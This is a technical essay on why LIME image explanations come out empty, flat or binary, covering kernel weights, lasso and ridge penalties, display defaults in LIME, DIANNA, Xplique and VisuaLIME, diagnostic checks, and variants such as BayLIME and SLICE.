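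The last row is the closest available estimate for the package's default settings, because the masks keep or hide each superpixel with nearly equal probability and all have the same weight. An index of 0.661 means two runs share about 16 of their top 20 superpixels. With about 1,000 masks, the seed still visibly affects the result, but much less than you would expect from the figure of 0.4.

Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds Gaussian noise to the image without hiding any regions, so it needs no fill. With 1,024 samples, its agreement was about 0.91 at all four widths. However, it measures how the classifier responds to small changes in a region, not to the region's removal.

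Tan and colleagues also calculate how many samples guarantee a given accuracy. For LIME, the number grows with the factor

$$d^{9}\,2^{8d}\,e^{8/\sigma^2}$$

and for GLIME-Binomial with

$$d^{5}\,e^{4/\sigma^2}$$

Both results give only a sufficient number of samples, and LIME may need far fewer, so they don't support the conclusion that LIME needs exponentially more samples. For LIME with cosine distance and no penalty, the sample size in Garreau and Mardaoui's guarantee grows with d⁷ and has no term that is exponential in d. The guarantee is still useless for choosing a sample size, because it includes a factor of e^(4/ν²), which is about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default kernel width ν.

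Ten people rated explanations from LIME and GLIME on a scale from 1 to 5. When the classifier was right, they rated how well the explanations matched their own understanding, and LIME averaged 2.96 and GLIME 3.37. When it was wrong, they rated how much the explanations helped them see why, and LIME averaged 2.33 and GLIME 3.42. If the LIME maps used the Euclidean setting, as in the main experiments, the participants were comparing GLIME with nearly empty maps.

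### What the default weights do

With cosine distance and the default width, the weights hardly matter. For an image with 50 superpixels, nearly all random masks have weights between about 0.3 and 0.7. 1,000 masks with these weights carry about as much information as 950 equally weighted ones, by the formula for effective sample size. The weights also barely change what LIME estimates. Their effect is about the same as weighting all masks equally and keeping each superpixel with a probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50.

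In *ULIME*, a thesis from Queen's University in Canada, Ansari used several data sets and models to compare weights based on an unnormalised distance, weights based on the normalised distance that LIME uses by default, and equal weights for all masks. The unnormalised distance gave poor explanations, while the other two options gave similarly good ones. He therefore proposes leaving out the weights, which also removes a setting that users can get wrong.

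This agrees with the arithmetic and with Tan and colleagues' results. In both studies, equal weights did better than weights based on an unsuitable distance. Neither result shows that the default cosine weights make LIME unstable.

Lin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by treating LIME as a fixed formula that turns the responses to all 2ᵈ masks into d scores. These scores approach Banzhaf values as the kernel widens. They calculated the difference between LIME's formula and the Banzhaf formula for 10, 15, 20 and 25 features, and found almost none at LIME's default widths. Because they read 0.25 as σ², their kernel for images was somewhat wider than LIME's actual kernel. With the actual kernel, LIME's formula is still close to the Banzhaf formula, especially for images with many superpixels.

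A default LIME map therefore says little about how the classifier behaves near the original image. It mostly describes the average effect of a superpixel when about half of the others are hidden. Tan and colleagues are right to criticise this, whichever distance the weights use. They report that LIME's samples on ImageNet lie at a distance of about 0.7 times the length of the image itself. (Blacking out half the pixels of an evenly lit image would give √0.5, or 0.71. Mean colours usually stay closer to the original.)

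### What happens when the kernel is narrower

With cosine distance, reducing the kernel width makes the explanation more local only up to a point. The table shows values calculated for 50 superpixels, 1,000 random masks and the package's kernel and penalty.

| Width | Weight of a half-hidden image | Sum of the 1,000 weights | Equally weighted masks with the same information | Part of a coefficient left after the penalty |
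|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 503 | 950 | 99% |
| 0.10 | 0.014 | 27 | 350 | 87% |
| 0.05 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.06 | 5 | 1% |

At a width of 0.05, the LIME package has the problem that Tan and colleagues describe, even with cosine distance. The penalty removes nearly all the differences between superpixels, and the remaining differences depend on about five masks, which change with the seed. The display may still mark a few regions, but these change from run to run.

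The narrow kernel also fails to make the samples local. At a width of 0.10, the weighted average mask still hides about 42% of the image, compared with 48% at the default width, because almost none of the sampled masks leave the image nearly intact.

Lin and colleagues found that LIME's scores approach those of occlusion as the kernel width goes to zero. At very small widths, the unmasked image has far more weight than the images with one superpixel hidden, and these have far more weight than all the others. Without a penalty, a surrogate with an intercept and one coefficient for each of the d superpixels can exactly match the responses to the unmasked image and the d images with one superpixel hidden, so each coefficient equals that superpixel's occlusion score. Lin and colleagues support this limit with calculations, not a proof.

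Their result assumes that the fit includes all possible masks and has no penalty, but an ordinary run satisfies neither condition. With 20 superpixels, there is only about a 2% chance that any of 1,000 random masks hides exactly one superpixel or none. Reducing the width in the package therefore leads to an empty or random map. Hiding the superpixels one at a time gives occlusion scores directly.

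For tabular data, *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) describes a trade-off between stability and fit. A narrower kernel lets a linear surrogate follow a curved classifier more closely around the input, so R² tends to rise, but repeated runs agree less. The method looks for the most stable explanation that still reaches an R² chosen by the user. The trade-off is less favourable on images, because narrowing the kernel leaves most samples with almost no weight and gives the surrogate few nearby examples to learn from.

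R² can be misleading because the package calculates it with the same sample weights as the fit. ELI5's *LIME*, the documentation of another explanation library, warns that a high score may mean only that most samples have very low weights. A surrogate with 50 coefficients and little or no penalty can fit five influential responses almost exactly and have an R² near 1, even if it predicts the other 995 badly.

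### Lasso penalties and exact zeros

A lasso penalty can empty a map more abruptly than ridge. The lasso in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, minimises half the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. For fair coin flips with equal weights, moving a positive coefficient from b to β raises the first part by (b − β)²/8, and the penalty adds λβ. The best value is

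$$\beta = \max(b-4\lambda,\ 0)$$

and negative coefficients move towards zero in the same way. With λ at 0.01, every coefficient moves 0.04 towards zero, and any effect smaller than 0.04 disappears completely. More masks don't help, because the lasso compares the penalty with the mean error. In scikit-learn's ridge regression, by contrast, the penalty competes with the sum of the errors, so its influence fades as the number of masks grows.

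The earlier classifier that needs only one of m superpixels to be visible shows the effect.

| Sufficient superpixels (m) | No penalty | Ridge, λ = 1 | Lasso, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.124 | 0.085 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.023 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0 |

(The ridge column assumes 1,000 masks of weight 0.5.)

With m = 5, the lasso map is binary, since five superpixels have the same positive score and all the others have exactly zero. This is a fair description of the classifier. If a small amount of noise makes a sixth region sufficient too, the response to the full image is still 1 and the unpenalised coefficients fall only from 0.063 to 0.031, but the lasso map goes from five marked regions to none.

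In a real run, sampling error can move a coefficient across the threshold. With 1,000 masks and m = 6, the random error in each coefficient is about 0.0075, so each of the six superpixels has roughly a 12% chance of exceeding the 0.04 threshold. The map may therefore be empty with one random seed and have one or two marked regions with another.

The original LIME paper's procedure avoids some of this because its final fit has no penalty, which restores the full coefficients of the superpixels that the lasso selected. A superpixel that the lasso drops still gets no coefficient.

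### Defaults in other libraries

Three libraries that offer LIME for images use very different combinations of distance and kernel width.

| Library | Distance | Width | Masks | Ridge penalty | Weight of a half-hidden image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | cosine, between masks | 0.25 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.50 |
| DIANNA | cosine, between masks | 25 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.9999 |
| Xplique | Euclidean, between images | 45 | 150 | 2 | depends on the pixel values |

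The values for DIANNA come from its *Source code for lime_image*, which passes the width and number of masks to the LIME package and leaves the distance at the package's default. The width of 25 is a hundred times the default for images. Lin and colleagues list the same value for text, but it isn't clear whether DIANNA took it from them. With this width and cosine distance, every mask has a weight of at least 0.999. DIANNA's version of LIME therefore weights all masks almost equally, as Ansari recommends, and with 5,000 masks the penalty has almost no effect.

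The Xplique library's documentation page *LIME* describes a distance between the original and masked images, measured over all their pixel values. The weights therefore depend on the image's size, scale and contrast. In a 224 × 224 colour photograph with pixel values from 0 to 1, hidden pixels become mid-grey by default. If the pixel values typically differ from that grey by 0.25, hiding half the pixels gives a distance of about 69. At a width of 45, the weight is then 0.31 if the kernel includes Garreau and Mardaoui's extra 2, and 0.10 if it doesn't. With only 150 masks and a penalty of 2, a coefficient would shrink by about 15% in the first case and 35% in the second.

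If the pixel values run from 0 to 255, the distances are hundreds of times larger and all the weights are practically zero, a problem Xplique's documentation warns about. Editing the photograph can have a similar but smaller effect. Raising its contrast by half would reduce the weights in the example from 0.31 to 0.07, or from 0.10 to 0.005, and the penalty would then remove about 40% or 90% of each coefficient. The map would fade even if the classifier's responses stayed the same.

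DIANNA also changes a setting that can turn a flat map into a binary one. The LIME package has a limit on the number of superpixels in the surrogate. The default is 100,000, so it keeps them all, but DIANNA's is 10. With a limit above six, the package fits the surrogate on all the superpixels, keeps those with the largest absolute coefficients, and refits it on those. DIANNA gives the rest a score of exactly zero, even when it returns scores instead of a mask. If 50 superpixels have nearly equal coefficients, ten of them will stand out and 40 will look irrelevant. Slight noise or a new seed can change which ten stand out.

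## Turning coefficients into a picture

Even when the surrogate includes every superpixel, the usual LIME picture is binary. The package's display function uses the coefficients to choose which regions to mark, then discards them, so a marked region with a coefficient of 0.31 looks the same as one with 0.05. The picture also doesn't show how close an unmarked region came to being marked. Garreau and Mardaoui do, however, see how easy the picture is to read as part of LIME's appeal.

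Garreau and Mardaoui also show that the coefficients are linear in the classifier's responses. If every response were a hundred times smaller, every coefficient would be too, but the default picture would not change.

### The display function and its options

The function is `get_image_and_mask`. The package's documentation and code give these defaults:

| Option | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
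| `num_features` | 5 | largest number of regions to mark |
| `positive_only` | on | marks only regions with positive coefficients |
| `negative_only` | off | marks only regions with negative coefficients |
| `min_weight` | 0 | leaves out coefficients smaller than this |
| `hide_rest` | off | blanks out everything that is not marked |

The `num_features` setting for the display is separate from the one that limits the surrogate, so changing one doesn't change the other.

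The display function returns a picture and an array with one number per pixel, 1 for marked and 0 for unmarked. (The code calls this array a mask, but it isn't one of the masks that hide superpixels.) At the default settings, the picture is the original photograph, and only the array records which pixels are marked. Users usually pass both to `mark_boundaries`, a scikit-image function that outlines the borders between regions with different labels. All marked pixels have the same label, so no line separates marked superpixels that touch, and five adjacent ones look like one large region.

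To see negative coefficients alone, the user has to turn `positive_only` off and `negative_only` on, because the function raises an error if both are on. With both off, it marks the regions with the largest absolute coefficients, which can leave out positive regions that the default picture marks. If the coefficients are 0.31, 0.12, −0.20, −0.18, −0.15 and −0.14, the default picture marks both positive regions. With both options off, the picture marks the 0.31 region and the four negative ones but not the 0.12 region.

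When both signs are shown, the function also treats a zero coefficient as positive. If a lasso leaves only two nonzero coefficients, the function still marks five regions, three of which have no effect in the surrogate. Setting `min_weight` to a small positive number prevents this.

### How a tiny change swaps two regions

Suppose the six largest coefficients are 0.310, 0.120, 0.0521, 0.0518, 0.0516 and 0.0514, and the rest are close to zero. The default picture marks the first five regions. If a small edit to the image raises the sixth coefficient by 0.0003, to 0.0517, it overtakes the fifth. One marked region disappears and another appears, possibly on the other side of the picture. The two selections share four of the six regions that appear in either, so their overlap is 4/6, or 0.67.

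The change is much larger when measured on the binary picture than on the coefficients. If each region contains 100 pixels, 200 pixels of the binary picture change by 1, so the picture moves by √200, or about 14. A graded map, which gives each pixel its region's coefficient, moves by only 0.0003 × √100, or 0.003. With noise of length 2, the ratio that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used would be about 7 for the binary picture and 0.0015 for the graded map.

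A new seed can have the same effect. With 1,000 masks and an unexplained standard deviation of 0.1 in the responses, each coefficient has a random error of about 0.006. The last four coefficients differ by at most 0.0007, so it is practically random which of them a run leaves out. Two runs leave out the same one about a quarter of the time, which gives an average overlap of

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\times 1+\tfrac{3}{4}\times\tfrac{2}{3}=0.75$$

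Marking two regions would avoid the problem here, because the gap between 0.120 and 0.0521 is much larger than the random error. Marking six would also work. The picture is unstable when the last marked region and the first unmarked one have nearly the same coefficient, and a fixed limit of five is applied without checking for this. As Rashid and colleagues point out, LIME leaves the number of regions to the user and offers no rule for choosing it.

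### Five regions, none or all of them

The default picture usually marks five regions even if the coefficients are pure noise. With 72 superpixels and random coefficients centred on zero, about 36 are positive, and the function marks the five largest. A second run with a new seed would mark another random five, with no region in common with the first about 69% of the time.

A picture can be empty because every coefficient is negative, which can happen when the model gives the class a low probability. By default, the package explains the five classes with the highest scores. For a clear photograph of a cat, one of these might be "fox", with a probability of 0.01. If hiding any part of the cat makes "fox" more likely, the coefficients might be −0.20, −0.15 and −0.05. The default picture for "fox" would then mark nothing, while the negative-only picture would mark all three regions.

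If an image has five or fewer superpixels and all their coefficients are positive, the function marks the whole image. After `mark_boundaries`, a fully marked image and an unmarked one both look like the original photograph, because neither has a border between marked and unmarked pixels.

Turning on `hide_rest` makes the two cases look different, because the fully marked picture is still the photograph but the empty one is blank. According to the documentation, the hidden part becomes grey, but the code sets its pixels to zero. Zero is black if pixel values run from 0 to 255, and mid-grey only if they run from −1 to 1, as some classifiers require.

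### Other rules for choosing regions

Other libraries use different rules, so the same coefficients can produce different pictures. According to R Documentation's *Display image explanations as superpixel areas*, the R version of LIME leaves out regions whose absolute coefficient is below 0.02 and by default shows only those that support the class. VisuaLIME marks regions in descending order until they cover about 20% of the image or reach a number chosen by the user. If the user asks for both positive and negative regions, each group gets half of that area.

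By default, DIANNA's *lime_image* shows superpixels with positive coefficients as 1 and those with negative coefficients as −1. It uses the same limit of ten superpixels for the fit and the display, so the picture shows every superpixel in the surrogate. If the image has ten or more superpixels, the picture shows exactly ten, even if their coefficients are practically zero. The picture therefore can't be empty, and pure noise looks like a mixture of evidence for and against the class.

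The earlier classifier's response rises evenly with the share of visible superpixels, so its map is flat, with a coefficient of 0.016 for each of 50 superpixels. If the superpixels are all the same size, the default display rules mark very different numbers of them.

| Library | Rule | Regions marked out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | up to five positive coefficients | 5 |
| R version | coefficients of at least 0.02 | 0 |
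| VisuaLIME | highest coefficients, up to about 20% of the area | about 10 |
| DIANNA | ten largest absolute coefficients | 10 |

All 50 regions matter equally, so none of these pictures describes the classifier well, though the empty one at least doesn't single out a few regions.

A threshold doesn't force a choice between regions with nearly equal coefficients. In the swap example, all six coefficients are above 0.02, so the R version would mark all six before and after the edit. But when many coefficients lie close to the threshold, a small change can move them all across it. The same gradual classifier would have coefficients of 0.0195 with 41 superpixels and 0.0205 with 39. If noise merged a few superpixels, leaving 39 instead of 41, the R picture would go from empty to fully marked.

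### VisuaLIME's criticism of the colours

VisuaLIME's developers wrote their own version of LIME after using the original package in a demonstration project, partly because the original gave them very little control over the picture. They also call the original's colouring "somewhat misleading". They say the opacity of a region's colour depends on the highest value of any colour channel in that part of the photograph, rather than on the region's coefficient.

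The criticism concerns the mode that shows both signs, because the positive-only and negative-only modes add no colour. In the current code, the coefficient's sign decides the colour and its size has no effect, as the criticism says. For a positive region, the code sets every pixel's green channel to the highest value in the whole photograph, and for a negative region it does the same with the red channel. VisuaLIME instead describes the value as the highest in the region.

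How clearly a mark shows up therefore depends on what was there before. If the photograph has at least one pixel at full brightness, the results are as follows.

| Original colour of the region | Marked as positive | Marked as negative |
|---|---|---|
| Black | bright green | bright red |
| Mid-grey | pale green | pink |
| White | white | white |
| Bright red | yellow | bright red |

A white region with a coefficient of 0.3 looks unmarked, while a black one with 0.001 turns bright green. In a picture of a white digit on black, the colour would show in the background but not in the strokes. Adding outlines with `mark_boundaries` makes the white regions visible but doesn't show which coefficients are large.

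VisuaLIME's own renderer lays a colour over the photograph and scales the colour's opacity with the coefficient, up to a maximum of 0.7. This lets readers distinguish strong regions from weak ones within a picture. To compare two pictures, they would also need to know which coefficient corresponds to the maximum opacity.

### Heatmaps and their colour scales

A heatmap colours each superpixel according to its coefficient. It keeps the values that the binary picture discards and doesn't have to include or exclude each region. In the swap example, a change of 0.0003 would be invisible in the heatmap.

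The choice of scale can undo this advantage. Many plotting tools, including Python's Matplotlib, by default assign the lowest value in a picture to one end of the colour range and the highest to the other. A coefficient β gets the position

$$c=\frac{\beta-\beta_{\min}}{\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min}}$$

where 0 and 1 are the two ends. In a flat map with coefficients between 0.0514 and 0.0521, this stretches a difference of 0.0007 over the full range. The map then appears to have strong and weak regions.

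A common alternative is to divide each coefficient by the largest absolute value among them, so that zero always has the same colour. The next table compares both methods with a fixed scale from −0.3 to 0.3. Values of 1 and −1 in the table represent the strongest colours.

| Coefficients | Stretched from lowest to highest | Divided by the largest | Fixed scale of ±0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0521, 0.0518, 0.0516, 0.0514 | 1, 0.57, 0.29, 0 | 1, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.17 for all four |
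| 0.0010, 0.0006, −0.0004, −0.0010 | 1, 0.8, 0.3, 0 | 1, 0.6, −0.4, −1 | practically 0 for all four |

Dividing by the largest coefficient makes the flat map look flat, but the map in the second row still gets the strongest colours at both ends. Only the fixed scale shows that this map is almost empty.

Scaling each picture separately can also make a region look different when its coefficient hasn't changed. Suppose an edit raises the largest coefficient from 0.12 to 0.31 while another region's coefficient stays at 0.05. If we divide each picture's coefficients by the largest one, that region's value falls from 0.42 to 0.16, so it looks fainter.

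Rashid and colleagues observe that the scale of the coefficients is not considered particularly relevant, since only their ratios matter. That is reasonable for ranking the regions of one image if the coefficients are well above the random error, but the ratio between 0.0010 and 0.0006 means nothing if the error is 0.006. Their own figures include the scale, which is the same for both heatmaps of the bunting and is printed below each heatmap of the hyena.

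### What to show

A LIME figure should show the signed coefficients as a heatmap, with zero in a neutral colour and a numbered scale beside it. The heatmaps for an original image and its noisy copy need the same scale, which can be based on the largest absolute coefficient in either one. If the figure also includes a binary map, the caption should say how many regions are marked and whether negative coefficients could appear.

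Readers also need to know how much the coefficients vary between seeds. Garreau and Mardaoui show this for their handwritten digit with a box plot for each superpixel. A small table can do the same. For the swap example, with a random error of 0.006, it would look roughly like this:

| Superpixel | Mean coefficient | Standard deviation over seeds | Runs that mark it in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
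| 1 | 0.310 | 0.006 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.006 | 100% |
| 3 to 6 | 0.051 to 0.052 | 0.006 | about 75% each |

The table makes it clear that superpixels 3 to 6 are tied, which a single top-five picture would hide.

The map should also be shown with measures of how well the surrogate fits. The package stores R² and the surrogate's prediction for the original image, which the user can compare with the classifier's actual response. This comparison distinguishes the two detectors that have the same coefficients, one needing all ten regions and the other any one of them. Both classifiers return 1 for the original image, but with equal weights and a very large sample, the surrogate predicts 0.01 for the first and 1.01 for the second. R² is about 0.01 for both, which shows that the surrogate explains little of the variation but doesn't distinguish the detectors.

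## Finding the cause of an empty, flat or binary map

Six checks usually narrow down the cause of a suspect LIME map. The first two use results that the LIME package returns with every explanation. The next three need the masks, the responses and the sample weights. The package doesn't keep the masks and responses after the fit, but its `data_labels` function returns both. Only the last check requires new runs. Changing one setting at a time is best, because the effects of a new fill and a new segmentation can cancel each other out.

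| Check | Reading | Likely cause | What to change first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | clearly different values behind a blank or all-or-nothing picture | display rule | draw a signed heatmap |
| | many exact zeros | a limit on the superpixels in the fit, or a lasso | the limit, then the penalty |
| Superpixels | about five or fewer | picture too small for quickshift's kernel | smaller kernel size |
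| | a hundred or more | too little effect per region | larger kernel size |
| | object and background in one region | missed boundary | shorter maximum distance |
| Responses | nearly all close to the original response | fill removes too little, or regions can replace each other | fill |
| | nearly all close to zero | fill disturbs the classifier, or the classifier needs many regions | fill, then number of superpixels |
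| | steady fall as masks hide more, little other variation | the amount visible matters, not the place | nothing, because a flat map may be correct |
| Effective number of samples | fewer than the superpixels | kernel too narrow for the distance | distance measure, then kernel width |
| R² | low although the responses vary | regions act together | larger superpixels |
| Ten seeds | coefficients vary as much between seeds as between regions | too few masks | four times as many masks |

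### Coefficients and superpixels

A coefficient is practically zero if it is no larger than its random error, which was 0.006 in the earlier example with 1,000 masks. With an error of that size, the map is empty if all the coefficients lie between −0.01 and 0.01, even if the picture clearly marks five regions. If they all lie between 0.05 and 0.06, the map is flat, because the values differ from zero but are nearly equal.

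The coefficient of variation (CV) can't replace this comparison. Rashid and colleagues treat an average CV below 1 as a sign of trouble, which works for flat maps but not for empty ones. If the coefficients of 50 superpixels are pure noise, the CV typically has a magnitude of about 10, while a clear map with one relevant superpixel has a CV of only 7.

The number of superpixels also affects how well repeated runs agree. On document images, *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* found that quickshift gave the least stable explanations, with an average rank correlation of 0.432 between runs. Regions that followed the document's layout gave more stable explanations, as did a plain 4 × 4 grid. When the layout regions were combined with a grid of 10 × 10 or finer, the explanations became less stable than with SLIC. This supports reducing the number of regions before increasing the number of masks.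 However, a 4 × 4 grid has only 16 coefficients to rank, and a stable ranking of large blocks may reveal little about what the classifier uses.

### Responses

The third check is to plot each response against the share of superpixels its mask hides, much as Rashid and colleagues do. Most of the default masks hide about half the superpixels, so it helps to add about ten masks at each of four other levels (10%, 25%, 75% and 90%) and one that hides every superpixel. With ten masks per level, this takes 41 extra calls to the classifier.

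If the response stays high even when everything is hidden, the fill removes too little. If it falls only when nearly everything is hidden, the classifier can probably recognise the object from any of several regions. If the responses are all close to zero, the classifier's top labels for the masked pictures are more informative than the score. Labels such as "maze" and "jigsaw puzzle" for a photograph of a dog suggest the classifier is reacting to the patches.

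A second fill is worth trying even if the first one looks harmless. In an example from *LIMEtree* (2020), some segments of a husky photograph were hidden. The classifier still gave "Eskimo dog" a probability of 77% when the fill was mean colours, but changing it to black altered the prediction drastically.

If the classifier's responses vary widely but the coefficients are still practically zero, the fill alone can't explain the map. The weights, the penalty or the way the regions act together must also contribute. Varied responses don't show that the fill was sensible, though, since a classifier may react strongly to black patches in some places and weakly in others.

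### Sample weights and R²

The effective number of samples, n_eff, is again the square of the summed sample weights divided by the sum of their squares. If n_eff is smaller than the number of superpixels, the fit has too little information to estimate all its coefficients reliably. Fixing this with more masks takes a lot of computation, as Tan and colleagues' two runs still disagreed with 16,384 masks each.

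The formula fails to detect two problems. First, it depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, so 1,000 masks that each have a weight of 10⁻⁶ give an n_eff of 1,000. Their weights add up to only 0.001, and a ridge penalty of 1 would shrink each coefficient to about 0.025% of its unpenalized value. Printing the sum of the weights as well would reveal this problem. In the LIME package, n_eff would also reveal it, because the unmasked picture always has a weight of 1 and n_eff would fall to about 1. Second, the formula ignores what the masks contain. A thousand copies of the unmasked picture have an n_eff of 1,000 but provide no information about any region.

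R² needs a yardstick as well, because a surrogate with many coefficients can fit noise. With d superpixels and n equally weighted masks, pure noise gives an average R² of d/(n − 1). For 1,000 masks, that is 0.05 with 50 superpixels and 0.20 with 200. Adjusted R² corrects for this:

$$\bar{R}^2=1-(1-R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-d-1}$$

An R² of 0.20 with 200 superpixels becomes 0. If the weights are very unequal, replacing n with n_eff gives a rough correction. A more reliable test is to draw a few hundred new masks and compare the surrogate's predictions with the classifier's responses.

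The coefficients can be accurate even when the surrogate predicts poorly. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* treats an explanation with an R² near 0 as unreliable, which is a reasonable warning but doesn't hold in every case. For a classifier that returns 1 only if five particular regions are visible, R² is just 0.16 in a very large sample. With 1,000 masks, though, each of the five coefficients is about six times its random error, so the map marks the right regions. R² is low because the regions act together, so using more masks would make the coefficients more precise without improving the surrogate's fit.

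A map can also be misleading when R² is high. Suppose each black patch lowers the probability of "dog" by 0.01, whatever it covers. The surrogate then fits perfectly, but the map describes the classifier's reaction to the black fill. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* calculates the weighted fit for every image and uses it to interpret each LIME map, which is good practice as long as the fill has passed its own check.

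### Ten seeds

The last check is to repeat the explanation with at least ten different random seeds for the masks, keeping the superpixels the same. Ten runs give the standard deviation of each coefficient to within about a quarter of its value. Averaging them also reduces the random error by a factor of √10, about as much as using ten times as many masks in a single run.

Agreement between seeds only shows that the sample is large enough. Every seed uses the same fill, so a fill that disturbs the classifier can give the same wrong map each time.

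Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, show a similar problem without images. They distinguish three sources of uncertainty in LIME: the random samples, the choice of settings such as sample size and proximity, and variation across inputs in how credible the explanation makes the model look. For one test, they built a data set with eight features and used a decision tree to divide it into six groups. In each group, only three features determined the label. They trained a random forest and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each group.

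The selected features varied between runs, and in several groups LIME favoured the features that separated the groups over those that mattered within the group. For one point, drawing the samples ten times closer recovered much of the local signal. More runs at the original distance could not have recovered it, because they would only have measured the same broad pattern more precisely. The comparison is imperfect because the forest may itself have relied on the separating features.

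Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to imitate COMPAS risk scores. They call LIME's explanations of this model trustworthy because the selected features varied little between 50 runs and were the same for two people. This is weak evidence, since consistently wrong explanations could produce the same results.

### Separating the causes after a small image change

If a map changes after a small edit to the image, three comparisons can separate the random masks, the classifier's responses and the superpixels:

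1. Explain the original image with different seeds, keeping the superpixels fixed.
2. Explain the altered image with the original superpixels and the same masks, and compare each result with the original explanation for that seed.
3. Let LIME divide the altered image again, and compare the new explanations with the original ones.

Each comparison should cover at least ten seeds. The third changes the number of coefficients, so all three should compare pixel maps. One suitable measure is the root-mean-square difference, which is the square root of the average squared difference across pixels.

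The following numbers are invented. They describe three photographs whose predicted probability stays the same after the edit.

| Photograph | New seeds only | Altered image, same masks and superpixels | Altered image, new superpixels | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.061 | random masks |
| B | 0.008 | 0.070 | 0.071 | responses to masked images |
| C | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.080 | moved boundaries |

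Someone who explained photograph C once before and once after the edit would find a difference of about 0.080 and might blame the classifier. If the three effects are unrelated, their squares add up, and the part due to the boundaries is

$$\sqrt{0.080^2-0.030^2-0.010^2}\approx 0.073$$

The boundaries account for about 84% of the squared difference, the masks for 14% and the responses for 2%. Using four times as many masks would halve the seed effect to 0.015 but lower the total only from 0.080 to 0.076. Keeping the original superpixels would lower the total to 0.032, even with new masks. For photograph A, more masks are the right remedy.

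Photograph B needs one more test, because the fill may have changed along with the image. The user can hide regions of the altered image with the fill from the original. If the difference stays at about 0.070, the classifier responds differently to the visible parts, and the new map may be correct. The test matters most for inpainters, which may generate different content after a tiny edit.

The shares are only estimates, because the effects can be related. For instance, an edit that moves an object's edge may change both the superpixels and the responses. If the number under the square root is negative, the boundary effect is too small to measure with these runs.

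*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) makes part of this distinction. It uses "stability" for agreement between repeated runs on one input and "regularity" for agreement between similar inputs. For images, a low regularity score would not show whether the responses or the superpixel boundaries had changed, unless the superpixels were fixed. The paper measures stability with cosine similarity, which ignores the overall size of the coefficients. If every coefficient in a second run were a tenth as large as in the first, the two runs would count as identical, even if the second map was practically empty.

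### Choosing the sample size automatically

Some methods build the seed check into the explainer. *S-LIME* uses a hypothesis test, based on the central limit theorem, to decide how many samples it needs for a stable choice of features. This works well when the gaps between features are clear, but the required sample can become very large when two features are nearly tied. For the coefficients of 0.0516 and 0.0514 in the earlier example, making the difference twice as large as its error would take about 7.2 million masks, so it makes more sense to report a tie.

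BayesLIME is a Bayesian method that Slack and colleagues developed in 2020. According to Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, it uses credible intervals to determine the sample size. A credible interval is a range that contains the coefficient with a stated probability, if the assumptions of the statistical model hold. For a map, these intervals are more useful than a single number per region because a reader can see which coefficients might be zero. However, they describe uncertainty in the fit, and a poor fill could shift a whole interval without widening it.

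### Adding prior knowledge

BayLIME, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, combines the masks with a prior estimate of each coefficient. In the simplest case, with a single feature and equal sample weights, the result is

$$\beta=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha w n}\,\mu_0+\frac{\alpha w n}{\lambda+\alpha w n}\,\hat\beta$$

Here μ₀ is the prior estimate and β̂ is the estimate from n samples of weight w. The parameter λ expresses confidence in the prior, and α expresses how closely the responses should follow the surrogate. With 100 samples of weight 1, the prior contributes 17% of the result if λ/α is 20 and 67% if λ/α is 200.

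Zhao and colleagues repeated explanations 200 times on housing data and used Kendall's W to measure how well the runs agreed. LIME's runs agreed very little with fewer than about 200 samples. BayLIME without prior information was no better, but informative priors raised the agreement, and Zhao and colleagues report the same patterns for images. The improvement is partly automatic, because every run uses the same prior. With no samples, the runs would agree perfectly but contain no new information about the image.

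A better test of accuracy used classifiers with backdoors, hidden rules that force a particular answer whenever a small trigger pattern appears, because the correct region is then known. Zhao and colleagues took their prior from NeuralCleanse, a tool that tries to reconstruct the trigger, and used the Jaccard index to measure the overlap between the marked area and the real trigger.

| Method | Overlap with the BadNet trigger | Overlap with the TrojanAttack trigger |
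|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.385 | 0.599 |
| BayLIME | 0.406 | 0.637 |
| NeuralCleanse alone | 0.000 | 0.150 |

BayLIME did slightly better than LIME even when the prior missed the trigger completely. In the example shown in the BayLIME paper, the reconstructed BadNet trigger lay close to the real one. The paper acknowledges that a bad prior can make an explanation "consistently and robustly bad", so a BayLIME user should also look at the estimate from the masks alone.

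### Removing regions whose sign changes

Bora, Terhörst and colleagues (2024), in *SLICE*, deal with superpixels that have a positive coefficient in one run and a negative one in the next. They measure this with sign entropy:

$$H=-p_+\log_2 p_+-p_-\log_2 p_-$$

Here p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that a superpixel's coefficient is positive or negative. The entropy is 0 if the coefficient always has the same sign, 0.47 if it is positive in nine runs out of ten, and 1 if it is positive in half of them.

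SLICE repeatedly resamples the masked images and fits a ridge regression to each resample. It drops the superpixels whose coefficients change sign between fits, then repeats the process without hiding them again. It also replaces the usual fill with a blur, choosing the blur strength that gives the highest adjusted R² for each image and classifier.

Bora and colleagues tested SLICE on 50 photographs from each of two data sets, with two classifiers and 20 runs per combination. SLICE was more consistent than both LIME and BayLIME. Blur alone helped more than dropping superpixels alone. For an Inception v3 classifier, SLICE took an average of 89 seconds per explanation, compared with 19 for LIME.

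Part of this result follows from the design. Half of the consistency measure is sign entropy, and SLICE removes superpixels with high sign entropy. The version of LIME in the comparison also filled hidden regions with black instead of mean colours. Bora and colleagues illustrate SLICE's blur with strengths of up to one pixel and a window of 5 × 5 pixels, which would leave most regions easy to recognise. SLICE may therefore measure the classifier's reaction to a slight loss of sharpness more than its reaction to a missing region.

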